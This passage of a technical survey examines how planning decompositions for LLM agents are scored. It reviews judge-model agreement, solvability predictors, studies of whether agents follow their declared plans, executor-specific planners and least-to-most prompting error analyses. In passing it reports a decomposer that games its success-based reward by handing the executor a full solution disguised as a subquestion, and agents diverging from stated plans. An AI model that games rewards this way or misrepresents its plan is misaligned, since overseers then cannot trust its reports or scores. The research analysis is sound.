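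A high correlation does not mean that the scores are right, because a judge that adds 20 points to every plan would correlate perfectly with one that adds none. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judge models scored the same 2,070 agent runs on one measure. Their rankings correlated at 0.92, but one judge's scores averaged 0.43 and the other's 0.60. A rule that accepted every plan scoring above 0.5 would give very different results depending on the judge.

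Agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that their scores are right. In *AdaPlanBench* (2026), the average of three LLM judges matched human ratings exactly in at least 60% of cases on six of eight dimensions. The exceptions were physical plausibility and effectiveness, arguably the two that matter most for whether a plan would work. Yet the three judges gave similar scores on every dimension, including these two, so they may have made the same mistakes.

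One likely cause is that judges respond to how a plan is written. *PersonalPlan* (2026) cites earlier findings that vague rubrics leave judges open to bias from long answers and certain keywords. To reduce this bias, it describes the behaviour that earns each of the scores 5, 3 and 1. For the question about the directors, a plan could earn a 5 if true answers to its subquestions would always settle the original question, a 3 if the subquestions are relevant but omit a necessary fact, and a 1 if they are irrelevant. The death-year split would then get a 3 however confidently the planner explained it, provided that the judge worked through the possible dates correctly, which a rubric cannot guarantee.

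### Predicting whether each part can be solved

A plan can look sensible and still fail because no available agent can do one of its parts. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, address this with a system called AOP. It has a planner and four agents, which write code, reason through mathematics, search the web and answer from common sense. Li and colleagues want every plan to meet three criteria:

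- **Solvability:** at least one agent can fully resolve each subtask on its own.
- **Completeness:** the subtasks together include all the necessary information from the original question.
- **Non-redundancy:** no subtask is irrelevant or repeats another.

Their example of a solvability problem comes from a question about how much tin would lower the melting point of 100 kg of copper to 800 °C. A planner might ask the search agent for the melting points of tin and copper together, and the search might fail because the request covers two things. Separate searches would be safer. By the same reasoning, "When were Directors A and B born?" should become two lookups.

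The direct way to test solvability is to send every subtask to every agent and examine the responses. With four subtasks and four agents, that means 16 calls for one plan. AOP instead uses a reward model, a small neural network that predicts how well an agent would do. Li and colleagues train it as follows:

1. The planner splits each training question and picks two of the four agents for every subtask.
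2. Those agents carry out the subtasks. A language model then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for correctness, relevance and completeness.
3. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a score *s* from 0 to 8. A fully correct response gets 5 to 8 and a partly correct one gets 1 to 4, but a zero on any rating makes the score 0.
4. The reward model receives the text of the subtask and the agent's description, both as vectors, and outputs a prediction *M*. Training adjusts the model to make the squared error (*s* − *M*)<sup>2</sup> as small as possible on average.

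The agents have to run to produce the reward model's training data, but the trained model can then score a new subtask without running them. AOP accepts an assignment if the predicted score is at least 5. If the best agent's predicted score is 1 or lower, the planner must replace the subtask. For scores between these thresholds, AOP checks whether an agent has already solved a similar subtask. If so, the planner rewords the new subtask to resemble the earlier one. If not, it splits the subtask further.

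In the directors example, the reward model might predict 8 for each of the four lookups and 4 for the combined question about both birth years. It might also predict 8 for each lookup in the death-year split, because both are easy. Solvability alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the faulty split from the sound one. If A's birth year were hard to find, the sound split would score lower than the faulty one.

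AOP checks the other two criteria with a detector, a language model prompted to look for gaps and repetition. Li and colleagues added it because more than 15% of plans in their first experiments were incomplete or redundant, even though the planner's instructions warned against both. The detector checks whether the subtasks cover the important nouns, numbers and requirements of the question. This catches a plan that omits a plane's passenger capacity when the question gives it. But the detector could easily miss the fault in the death-year split, because the subtasks mention both directors and the words "birth year" do not appear in the question "Which of two film directors lived longer?"

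Li and colleagues also had a language model mark finished plans as passing or failing each criterion.

| Plans that passed | Solvability | Completeness | Non-redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 82.2% | 98.6% |
| AOP | 93.8% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

The comparison favours AOP because it revises its plans to meet these same criteria before evaluation. AOP answered 43.7% of 292 test questions correctly, compared with 38.7% without the reward model and 36.6% without the detector. These results suggest that the checks are useful in this system, but not whether better grades predict success more generally. The quality of the training scores also mattered, as final accuracy rose to 46.9% when people rather than a language model rated the responses.

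The reward model performed fairly well on new questions. After training on the original dataset, Husky-QA, it gave 32.0% accuracy on DROP, compared with 34.0% for a model trained for DROP. On IIRC, the figures were 39.0% and 41.5%. New agents are likely to be harder. The reward model's only information about an agent is its description, and four descriptions are very few for learning how descriptions relate to ability. If an engineer replaced the search agent's underlying model with a weaker one and kept the description, the predictions would stay the same. AOP's growing record of solved subtasks could help it adapt, but a new agent starts without a record. The problem is greater in a system like SwarmBench, where the orchestrator creates its subagents' roles during the run, so the predictor would have to score agents that did not exist during its training.

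## Do decomposition scores predict success, and does that depend on the executor?

If a decomposition score is informative, plans with higher scores should succeed more often. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested this and found almost no relationship between score and success. It also measured whether agents followed their plans and how much the execution method mattered, which helps narrow down the reasons.

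### Running every kind of plan on every task

The researchers gave three language models four sets of tasks. ALFWorld has 134 simulated household chores, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. Mind2Web and WebArena have 1,341 and 204 tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems to fix. Each model worked in three conditions:

- **Flat ReAct:** The model writes no plan. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.
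- **Plan+ReAct:** The model writes a plan, which stays in the prompt while the same step-by-step loop runs. Nothing forces the model to follow it.
- **Planning-as-Routing:** The model picks one of four planning modes, and a program written for that mode controls the run.

A predefined plan is fixed at the start, while a sequential plan can change after each result. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to workers. In search mode, the model writes up to four alternative plans, runs each from a fresh start and has a judge pick the best run.

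The researchers also ran all four modes on every task, not only the one the model would have picked, to separate the choice of mode from its execution. In the last two rows of the table, a task counts as solved if any attempt solved it.

| ALFWorld tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ReAct | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan+ReAct | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
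| Sequential | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Search | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |
| All four modes, one attempt each | 95.3% | 92.5% | 84.1% |
| Best single mode, three attempts | 97.8% | 94.0% | 81.3% |

Search was the best of the four modes for DeepSeek and the worst for Gemma. Each model wrote and carried out its own plans, so Gemma's poor result with search could come from either its planning or its execution.

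Running all four modes solved 84.1% of tasks for Gemma, compared with 60.0% for its best single mode. Extra attempts could explain this gain even if different tasks don't need different kinds of plan, since three attempts with the best single mode did about as well. Across ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, the difference in task success between the two approaches ranged from −2.5 to +2.7 percentage points. When the models chose a mode for each task, they did no better than the same mix of modes assigned at random.

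### Why judged quality barely predicted success

A judge model rated the ALFWorld plans of DeepSeek and Qwen from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes. The study reports 20 correlations between these scores and success, covering two models, five ways of running a plan and two repetitions. They range from −0.061 to +0.181, and 11 are negative. The largest accounts for only about 3% of the variation in success. With 134 tasks, a score unrelated to success would produce a correlation beyond ±0.17 about one time in 20, so chance alone could explain the only one of the 20 that is that large.

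The average scores were no better for choosing a mode. DeepSeek's search plans averaged 2.53 and solved 91% of tasks, while its sequential plans averaged 2.84 and solved 64%. The rubric may partly explain this, because plans lose points for unnecessary steps and a search plan lists several routes when only one will be needed.

One explanation is that the agents ignored their plans. For the Plan+ReAct runs, a rule-based program counted a plan's structure as kept only if every step it could check appeared in the agent's actions in the planned order. The study's abstract reports that 22–45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench met this standard, but the full results range from 12.1% for Gemma on SWE-bench to 44.6% for DeepSeek on Mind2Web. For WebArena, the text gives 65.6–69.1% but the table gives 42.2–67.9%. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept the structure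 of 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

This test is strict because one skipped step fails the whole plan. Qwen's ALFWorld plans averaged 6.1 steps, and 23.7% passed. An agent that followed each step 79% of the time, independently of the others, would have about the same pass rate. The test is also unreliable. Two people who reviewed 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, a kappa of 0.35. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one reviewer and 0.34 with the other.

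Ignored plans cannot be the main reason the correlations are weak. In the predefined and sequential modes, the programs work through the plan in order, yet the correlations were between −0.061 and +0.095.

Another problem is that the judge gave most plans high scores. DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 out of 3, so at most about 16% of them can have scored below 3. With so few lower scores, a small correlation can reflect a large difference in success rates. For example, if 84% of plans scored 3, the rest scored 2, and 64% of all tasks succeeded, a correlation of 0.18 would mean that plans scoring 3 succeeded about 24 percentage points more often than plans scoring 2. The correlations for DeepSeek's sequential plans were slightly negative, but 134 tasks are too few to rule out a real advantage of ten percentage points for higher-scoring plans. Qwen's search plans averaged only 1.94,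 which left more room for scores to differ, and they had the two highest correlations.

The judge, Gemma-4, may also have rated plan quality poorly. It solved only 11.2% of ALFWorld tasks without a plan, so it may be unable to identify good plans for them. The study compares its structure-checking program with human reviewers but reports no such comparison for the plan-quality ratings.

The last possibility is that the quality of a plan depends on the executor. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 in both sequential mode and Plan+ReAct, but the success rate was 64% in sequential mode and 48% under Plan+ReAct. However, the plans differed between the two modes, and sequential mode allows revisions. A cleaner test would keep the executor fixed and compare a planner that had learned from that executor's behaviour with one that had not.

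### Training a planner for one executor

*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on small programming tasks. The system sees a few inputs with their outputs and has to find a program that turns each input into its output. To turn [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], for example, a program can subtract 2 from every number, keep the positive results and double them. The planner predicts the list after the next step, which here is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], and the executor writes an operation to produce it.

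A planner that has learned only to copy gold subgoals might predict [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. Three of the five numbers match the gold subgoal, so the prediction scores well on similarity. But no available operation can produce it, partly because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers.

To avoid such near misses, Zenkner and colleagues train the executor first and freeze it. They then train the planner to match gold subgoals and, at the same time, reward it for helping the executor:

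1. The planner produces two subgoals, one sampled at random from its predictions and one that it rates as most probable.
2. For each subgoal, the executor assigns a probability to the correct next operation, which comes from a gold program.
3. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.
4. If the sampled subgoal has the higher reward, training makes it more likely in future. If it has the lower reward, training makes it less likely.

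Suppose the executor gives the correct operation a probability of 0.8 after the sampled subgoal and 0.5 after the other subgoal. The difference in reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47, so the sampled subgoal becomes more likely.

This reward does not use the gold subgoal, so a different subgoal can earn more than the gold one if it makes the executor more likely to write the correct operation. The reward still favours the operations in the gold program, even when another program would also work.

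The table compares this planner with one trained only to match gold subgoals. Both used the same executor, and the rows marked "longer" cover programs longer than any in training. The first two columns of figures measure single steps, with all earlier steps correct.

| Task set | Planner's training | Subgoals that match gold | Correct operations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | Gold only | 79.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
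| Deepcoder | Gold and executor | 31.7% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Deepcoder, longer | Gold only | 63.3% | 64.3% | 33.3% |
| Deepcoder, longer | Gold and executor | 21.5% | 79.8% | 40.7% |
| Lambdabeam | Gold only | 69.9% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Lambdabeam | Gold and executor | 33.7% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Lambdabeam, longer | Gold only | 48.5% | 41.3% | 28.5% |
| Lambdabeam, longer | Gold and executor | 21.4% | 49.0% | 32.5% |

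Ranking the two planners by agreement with the gold decomposition would put the worse one first every time. In the second row, 87.2% of operations were correct, but only 31.7% of subgoals matched the gold ones. The executor therefore wrote the correct operation after a subgoal that didn't match in at least 55% of steps.

With the gold subgoals, the same executor solved 94.7% of the standard Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either planner. However, the planner trained with executor feedback solved about 63 of 2,000 Deepcoder tasks on which the gold subgoals failed. Agreement with the gold subgoals did not work as a score mainly because planners make mistakes, and a nearly correct subgoal can be less useful than a quite different one.

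Executor feedback alone was not enough to train the planner. When Zenkner and colleagues removed the training on gold subgoals, the planner's subgoals matched the gold ones only 2–9% of the time in training, and the planner solved fewer than 20% of test tasks. The executor could still recover many of the correct operations on the training tasks, so the planner had probably learned hints that worked only on those tasks.

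The results also depend on whether a task can be split in more than one way. In Robustfill, a third set of tasks, the program builds a string from left to right, which fixes the order of the subgoals. Each planner solved 94.1% of those tasks.

The executor in these experiments was unusual because it first learned to write the next operation from the whole task and received subgoals only later. This may have widened the gap between gold subgoals and useful ones. Exedec, an earlier system, trains its executor on gold subtasks. The new method beat Exedec by a statistically significant margin on the longer Deepcoder tasks and both Lambdabeam sets, but not on the standard Deepcoder tasks.

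The evidence for language models is weaker. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B solved 61 of 200 Deepcoder tasks after extra training on gold subgoals, and 69 when the same amount of extra training also included executor feedback. The second version solved 13 tasks that the first missed and failed on 5 that the first solved. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

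### When gold splits and completed subgoals predict success

In *ReSo*, Zhou, Geng and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result for gold decompositions. Their system splits mathematics and science questions into linked parts and chooses an agent for each. Gold decompositions consistently gave the highest accuracy. Those of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for decomposition came second, ahead of GPT-4o's.

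The way the questions were made helps explain this. A program links existing problems at random, so that the answer to one supplies a number for another. The gold decomposition is the list of original problems and links. Any other split would have to cut across those problems, so there is little room for a good alternative, much as in Robustfill.

In *JHiMA-WebRL*, Mondal and Wang (2026) found that the share of subgoals an agent completed predicted its success on 154 website tasks. Their planner writes a list of subgoals from the instruction and the first screenshot, and a second model carries them out. After each run, a judge model reads the actions and screenshots and decides which subgoals the agent completed. The share of completed subgoals separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.838, which means that a random successful run has a higher share than a random failed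 run about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

Completing a subgoal doesn't show that it was a good choice. The judge scores what happened during the run, so a capable executor raises both the completion rate and the success rate. A plan whose only subgoal is "complete the task" would have a perfect AUROC if the judge made no mistakes, even though it splits nothing. A high AUROC at least suggests that the subgoals are relevant. The AUROC would be 0.5 for the death-year split, because a reliable executor always completes both lookups.

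The AUROC also barely changed when the system improved. After Mondal and Wang trained the planner and executor together by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, success rose from 35.1% to 37.2%, but the AUROC only went from 0.836 to 0.838. When they trained only the executor, success fell to 33.4%. That would make sense if the planner and executor have to suit each other, but differences of two to four points are small for a test of this size.

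Agents can also succeed without completing their plans. In the plan-declaration study, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans for SWE-bench averaged 13.7 steps, and the agent completed about two of them. It finished the entire plan in 0.5% of runs but solved 44.2% of the problems, more than in any other mode. The low completion rate mostly reflected how finely the planner had divided the work.

### How large should a part be?

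This question of size arises in fact-checking, where a planner splits a text into smaller claims and a verifier compares each one with evidence. "Director A lived from 1900 to 1980" could stay as one claim or become two, one for each date. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier may not be able to handle claims of the size it receives, and that nobody can directly observe which size suits it best.

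In their tests, very fine and very coarse splits both did worse than an intermediate one. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. FActScore produced 22.9 claims per text and reached 64.3%, DyDecomp produced 1.7 and reached 64.7%, and the planner of Magomere and colleagues produced 8.1 and reached 71.4%. Claim size is only part of the explanation, because DyDecomp used a different verifier and the methods also word claims differently.

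The best size for each part can depend on the verifier. Suppose a sentence contains eight facts, and the system accepts it only if the verifier accepts every part. The planner can split the sentence into eight parts with one fact each or two parts with four facts each. Verifier X wrongly rejects 1% of true parts. It catches a false fact 95% of the time when the fact is alone in its part, but only 60% of the time when the fact is grouped with three others. Verifier Y wrongly rejects 8% of true parts, and it catches a false fact 95% of the time when alone and 90% of the time when grouped.

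| Invented figures | Eight parts | Two parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier X:** true sentences accepted | 92% | 98% |
| **Verifier X:** sentences with one false fact rejected | 95% | 60% |
| **Verifier X: balanced accuracy** | **94%** | **79%** |
| **Verifier Y:** true sentences accepted | 51% | 85% |
| **Verifier Y:** sentences with one false fact rejected | 97% | 91% |
| **Verifier Y: balanced accuracy** | **74%** | **88%** |

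The calculation treats the verifier's errors as independent. Verifier X does better with small parts because it overlooks details in long claims, while Verifier Y does better with large parts because each additional part gives it another chance to reject a true one.

Magomere and colleagues' training results are consistent with this, although their study did not vary size and verifier together. A planner rewarded only for correct formatting and for helping one verifier made fewer claims. On single sentences from the PerplexityAI chatbot, the average fell from 2.0 to 1.5 claims, and the F1 score rose from 67.5 to 72.7. On FELM, a set of longer ChatGPT answers, the average fell from 5.1 to 3.4 claims, and F1 fell from 68.6 to 64.9. The verifier was the same in both cases, so the best size also depends on the text and the evidence.

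They also paired their final planner, which was trained with added rewards for claim quality, with a verifier not used in its training. It still beat an untrained planner on four of six test sets. On multi-sentence ChatGPT passages, it led the untrained planner by 5.7 points of balanced accuracy with the original verifier but trailed by 3.8 with the new one. It remained ahead on that set by F1, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the planner's advantage depends on the verifier. Most of what the planner learned seems to have helped both verifiers.

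### Soundness and usefulness

These results make more sense if a decomposition can be good in two ways. It is sound if correct answers to the subquestions settle the original question, so a sound decomposition will work for any executor that can answer them, given a competent aggregator. Its usefulness is how often a particular executor reaches the right answer with it, which can change with a different executor.

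To find out which of two directors lived longer, it is sound to look up either their birth and death years or their ages at death. One executor might search a database of dates, while another might search obituaries, which usually state an age but often omit the year of birth.

| Chance that every lookup is correct (invented figures) | Database executor | Obituary executor |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0.98<sup>4</sup> = 92% | 0.85<sup>4</sup> = 52% |
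| Two ages | 0.80<sup>2</sup> = 64% | 0.97<sup>2</sup> = 94% |

Neither split is more useful in general. An evaluator can confirm that both are sound by reading them, but has to test each executor to find out which split to give it.

An unsound split can be useful too. In the programming experiments, the system never checks whether an operation produces the list the planner specified, so even an impossible list can work as a hint if it leads the executor to the correct operation. The same hint may not help another executor, and Zenkner and colleagues note that their planner needs retraining whenever the executor changes.

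Many scoring schemes combine requirements that depend on the verifier with requirements that don't. Magomere and colleagues, for example, list five requirements for a good set of claims. One is that the claims cover every checkable fact in the sentence, which doesn't depend on the verifier. Another is that each claim matches the verifier's expected input size. If an evaluator averages such requirements into one score, replacing the verifier can make the score wrong even if the claims don't change.

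## What has least-to-most prompting shown about where errors arise?

Least-to-most prompting uses one prompt to split a problem into subproblems and others to solve them, so a researcher can read the subproblems and see where a run went wrong. Most of the research dates from 2022 to 2024 and used versions of GPT-3. Its accuracy figures are out of date, but tests of newer models raise the same problems of interpretation.

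### How the method works

Zhou and colleagues took the name from educational psychology, where it means a series of prompts that helps a student learn a skill. Their method has four steps:

1. The first prompt contains a few examples of splitting, followed by the new problem. The model lists simpler subproblems, from easiest to hardest.
2. A program adds the original problem to the end of the list.
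3. The second prompt contains examples of solving, followed by the first subproblem. The model answers it.
4. The program adds that answer to the prompt and asks the next subproblem. This continues until the model has answered the original problem.

Suppose a baker fills six trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50, and the problem is to find how many are left. The model might list one subproblem, "How many rolls did the baker make?", and answer 72. It then uses that answer to solve the original problem, subtracting 50 to get 22.

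Least-to-most prompting has no separate aggregator. The last call both combines the earlier answers and answers the original problem, so a subtraction mistake there counts as a solving error. Like RDD's merging step, that call could also hide a bad split by solving the whole problem itself.

### What the original paper measured

Zhou and colleagues mainly compared the final accuracy of least-to-most prompting with that of chain-of-thought prompting, using code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In one task, the model joined the last letters of a list of words. In another, SCAN, it translated commands such as "run left and walk" into sequences of actions. DROP consists of numerical questions about passages, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

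| Final answers right | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| DROP, American football | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other topics | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

Least-to-most prompting helped most on problems that are easy to split into subproblems. On GSM8K, its overall gain over chain-of-thought prompting was small, and it vanished when the researchers wrote better prompts. With seven handwritten examples of splitting problems and four of solving them, least-to-most prompting scored 68.0%, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 68.6% with the same four problems as examples.

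The researchers also read samples of failed runs. On the last-letter task, the splitting prompt made no mistakes on lists of up to 12 words, so the failures came later. In 19 of 20 failures on 12-word lists, the model dropped or added a letter while joining. For example, it added "w" to "dte" and got "dte". Longer lists need more joins, and RDD later overtook least-to-most prompting on them. On SCAN, all 13 failures were translation errors. In six, the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" following "around", and in seven it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order.

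The 20 failures sampled from DROP were more varied. Four came from errors in decomposition and 13 from errors in solving, and the other three had wrong reference answers. In one of the solving errors, the question asked what percentage of a town's residents in 2000 were not of two or more races. The model sensibly asked first for the percentage who were, which the passage gave as 2.18%, but it then added an unrelated 3.64% and answered 94.18% instead of 97.82%.

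In one of the splitting failures, the model merely reworded the original question, which is a sound split but a useless one.

Excluding the three cases with wrong reference answers, splitting accounts for 4 of 17 failures, or 24%. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that most DROP problems are trivial to split, so the share could be higher on harder tasks.

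### Does a supplied split identify the fault?

For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They observed that, given a handmade decomposition, the model could eventually solve almost every problem it had previously failed. They mention this in passing and give no accuracy figure. Taken at face value, it would mean that better decompositions could raise accuracy from 62% to nearly 100%, and that most errors come from decomposition.

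But solving a problem with a new split does not show that the model's original split was wrong. The model may have split the problem correctly and then made an arithmetic error. A new split gives it another attempt, and a finer split also makes each calculation easier. "Eventually" could also mean after several tries. If a model solved a problem 60% of the time with any reasonable split, and its attempts were independent, it would have a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in five attempts.

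A handmade split can also contain much of the solution. In the bakery problem, "How many rolls did the baker make?" specifies the quantity to find. "What is 6 × 12?" also supplies the numbers and the operation, and "How many of the 72 rolls are left?" includes an intermediate answer. A person who already knows the solution can easily write the second or third kind of question while meaning to write the first.

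Models can learn to do the same. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write subquestions that would help another model reach the right answer. In one version, they rewarded the average success of single attempts and did not require a list of subquestions. For a problem about how many students belong to two clubs, that version's "subquestion" was a complete solution, including the answer, 5. The standard version wrote two vague questions about applying set theory. A score based only on whether the executor succeeds would favour the complete solution.

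Zhou and colleagues partly accept this point about their own result, remarking that someone who has broken a math problem into solvable parts has essentially solved it. The result is good evidence that the model could carry out the individual steps of most GSM8K problems, but weak evidence that its own splits were faulty. To check the splits, they would have had to grade the model's original subquestions on the failed problems, as they did for DROP.

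### One decomposition, four levels of accuracy

In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) extended least-to-most prompting to CFQ, a task that involves translating English questions about films into database queries. These questions are harder to split than SCAN commands, and their parts depend on each other. For instance, the phrase "a art director" translates to a different part of the query depending on the rest of the sentence.

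Dynamic least-to-most prompting first has the model parse the question into a tree of phrases. A program then picks examples whose trees contain similar phrases. Finally, the model translates simplified versions of the question in order of increasing complexity, ending with the full question.

While developing the method, the researchers tested it on 100 questions, adding one component at a time.

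| Components | Queries right | Type errors | Missing combinations | Other listed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples chosen by the parse | 55 | 24 | 11 | 6 |
| + brackets showing the structure | 67 | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| + subproblems solved in order | 83 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| + fixed examples of basic subproblems | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The brackets showed the model which words belong together and slightly reduced several types of error. Solving the subproblems in order stopped the model from leaving out combinations. For example, a question about who edited and directed two films needs four conditions, one for each pairing of a job with a film. The last component, a set of basic subproblems with worked solutions included in every prompt, eliminated the type errors, in which the model wrongly added or omitted a condition such as "is a person". CFQ has its own conventions about when to include these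 conditions, so the model probably needed examples to learn them.

All four rows rely on the same parsing method, including the 55% version, which uses the parse to choose its examples. The 44-point rise therefore came from using the decomposition better, not from improving it. An evaluator who judged the parser by final answers would have rated it poor in the first row and excellent in the last.

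The experiment did not include a condition without decomposition. On a separate sample of 500 questions, ordinary prompting with examples chosen by word overlap scored 69.8%, chain-of-thought prompting 75.4% and the full method 94.4%, each with a single attempt. Choosing examples by the parse may therefore have helped little by itself, although the samples and the numbers of examples differed. Drozdov and colleagues had no gold parses for comparison and checked the decompositions only by reading some of them.

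### Replacing one part at a time

Least-to-most prompting lists all its subproblems at the start and must end by asking the model the whole question. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions. Its planner writes each step after receiving the earlier answers and sends it to a handler, a component for one type of subtask. A handler can be a prompt, a further decomposition or an ordinary program such as a search engine. Because the handlers are separate, an engineer can easily run swap experiments that replace one handler and leave the others unchanged.

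Some errors came from extracting the final answer rather than from splitting or solving the problem. Chain-of-thought systems commonly extracted the final number by looking for the words "answer is", which missed correct solutions that ended differently, such as "he will need 4 × 30 / 15 = 8 packs of gum". When a language model did the extraction instead, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on 200 problems from the arithmetic set MultiArith, and from 36% to 50.6% on 300 GSM8K problems. Sorting every failure into "bad split" or "bad solution" would have misclassified these cases.

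Khot and colleagues also tried splitting tasks in different ways. Two ways of dividing a letter-joining task gave identical scores. For reversing a list, removing one item at a time worked better on long lists than halving the list, but took more calls. In the failures they read from the letter task and from a set of questions about invented films, they found only errors in carrying out subtasks. One film answer, for example, missed an award because a handler had listed only two of a writer's three films. However, the researchers had given the planner handwritten examples of the right split for each task, so it had little chance to go wrong.

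Their work also makes the distinction between splitting and solving less clear. GPT-3 often failed to find the letter at a given position in a word. The researchers fixed this by splitting the subtask further, into listing the letters with their positions and then picking one. The original failure could count as a solving error or as a split that was too coarse for GPT-3.

### Where off-topic answers came from

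Questions that require searching for facts introduce another source of error. In *Dr3*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-3 system that splits a question, searches Wikipedia for each part and composes an answer. About a third of the system's wrong answers were off-topic, such as a person's name in reply to "In which year?".

The researchers traced 112 off-topic answers from a set of 500 questions to their causes:

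- **Decomposition (31%):** The model misunderstood the question or lost a keyword while splitting it.
- **Subquestions (62%):** The model planned a step badly, lacked the right passage or misread what it found. Missing passages alone caused 41% of all the off-topic answers.
- **Composition (7%):** The model overlooked part of the question or its own findings when it wrote the final answer.

Two-thirds of the subquestion errors were failures to find the right passage, and a better planner would not have supplied passages missing from the database. The sample also leaves out many faulty splits. For example, asking only for two directors' death years always leads to a director's name, which is on-topic even when wrong.

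Dr3 repairs off-topic answers by redoing the steps in reverse order. It first composes the answer again, then tries other passages, and finally rewrites the decomposition, stopping when a judge model accepts the answer as on-topic. Composing again cut the off-topic rate from 23.7% to 18.1%, removing about a quarter of the off-topic answers, although composition had caused only 7% of them. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model rereads the whole run when it composes again and corrects earlier mistakes. Composing again also had the advantage of being tried first. New passages then lowered the rate to 9.8%, and new decompositions lowered it to 7.4%.

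As with the handmade splits for GSM8K, the step that repairs an error may not be the one that caused it. Most of the repairs did not produce correct answers, and exact-match accuracy rose only from 31.0% to 33.8%.

### Do subquestions help newer models?

Recent tests differ in what they supply along with the subquestions. *Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning (2025)* reports that, on about 2,200 questions about pictures, giving the model true subquestions and their answers raised accuracy from 85.1% to 91.7%. A single pair raised it to 89.5%. The answers contain facts about the picture, so the test does not isolate the benefit of splitting the question. Subquestions can also suggest the final answer. For "What is at the base of the vase?", the system's own subquestion was "Are there limes in the vase?", and its final answer was "Limes".

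When Chen and colleagues supplied only subquestions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher on mathematics problems, both on single attempts and on the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. They also kept this model fixed as the executor and changed the decomposer. Across four test sets, the average on the several-attempts measure was 34.2% with an untrained decomposer and 38.2% with a trained one. This is direct evidence that better subquestions help, but the executor is a small model, not a modern reasoning model.

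*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,417 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Each model answered the gold subquestions in one condition and wrote the whole decomposition itself in another. The second column below gives the word overlap with the gold sub-answers, where 1 is a perfect score. The last two columns show how much of the gold decomposition the models' own versions recovered.

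| Model | Sub-answers, given gold subquestions | Gold steps recovered | Gold dependencies recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.697 | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.468 | 93.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.579 | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.419 | 86.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.625 | 80.0% | 61.2% |

The stronger models rarely missed a gold step, but models given a decomposition still sometimes answered its sub-questions poorly. Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode raised its sub-answer score by 0.16 but the share of gold steps it recovered by only 1.5 percentage points. This suggests that reasoning helps more with answering sub-questions than with decomposing the original question, at least for questions of this type.

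The sub-answer scores probably overstate the number of mistakes. Word overlap penalises correct answers that contain extra words, which might explain why GPT-5 scored below the older Llama model and why Qwen's scores fell as the models got larger. Weaker models also still struggled to split longer questions into steps. On four-step questions, Llama recovered 59% of the steps and wrote about one too few on average, while Claude still recovered 92%.

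Liu and colleagues also tested whether putting the complete gold decomposition into the prompt made the models' confidence estimates better at separating right final answers from wrong ones. It helped little. Using the same decomposition to calculate confidence step by step worked better, but the advantage shrank when the dependencies came from a model instead of the gold decomposition.

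## What did human factored-cognition experiments measure?

Ought's experiments tested whether people "who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018) could answer difficult questions together. In least-to-most prompting, by contrast, the model that answers a subproblem can read the whole problem.

In a May 2018 presentation, Ought described the basic unit as a workspace, a page with one question and a notepad. The person who opens it can answer the question or ask subquestions, each of which goes to a different person in a new workspace, so the workspaces form a tree. Someone who works on a problem for a week builds up knowledge that they never write down. If nobody gets more than about 15 minutes, everything that matters has to be in the written questions and answers, which a machine-learning system could later learn to imitate.

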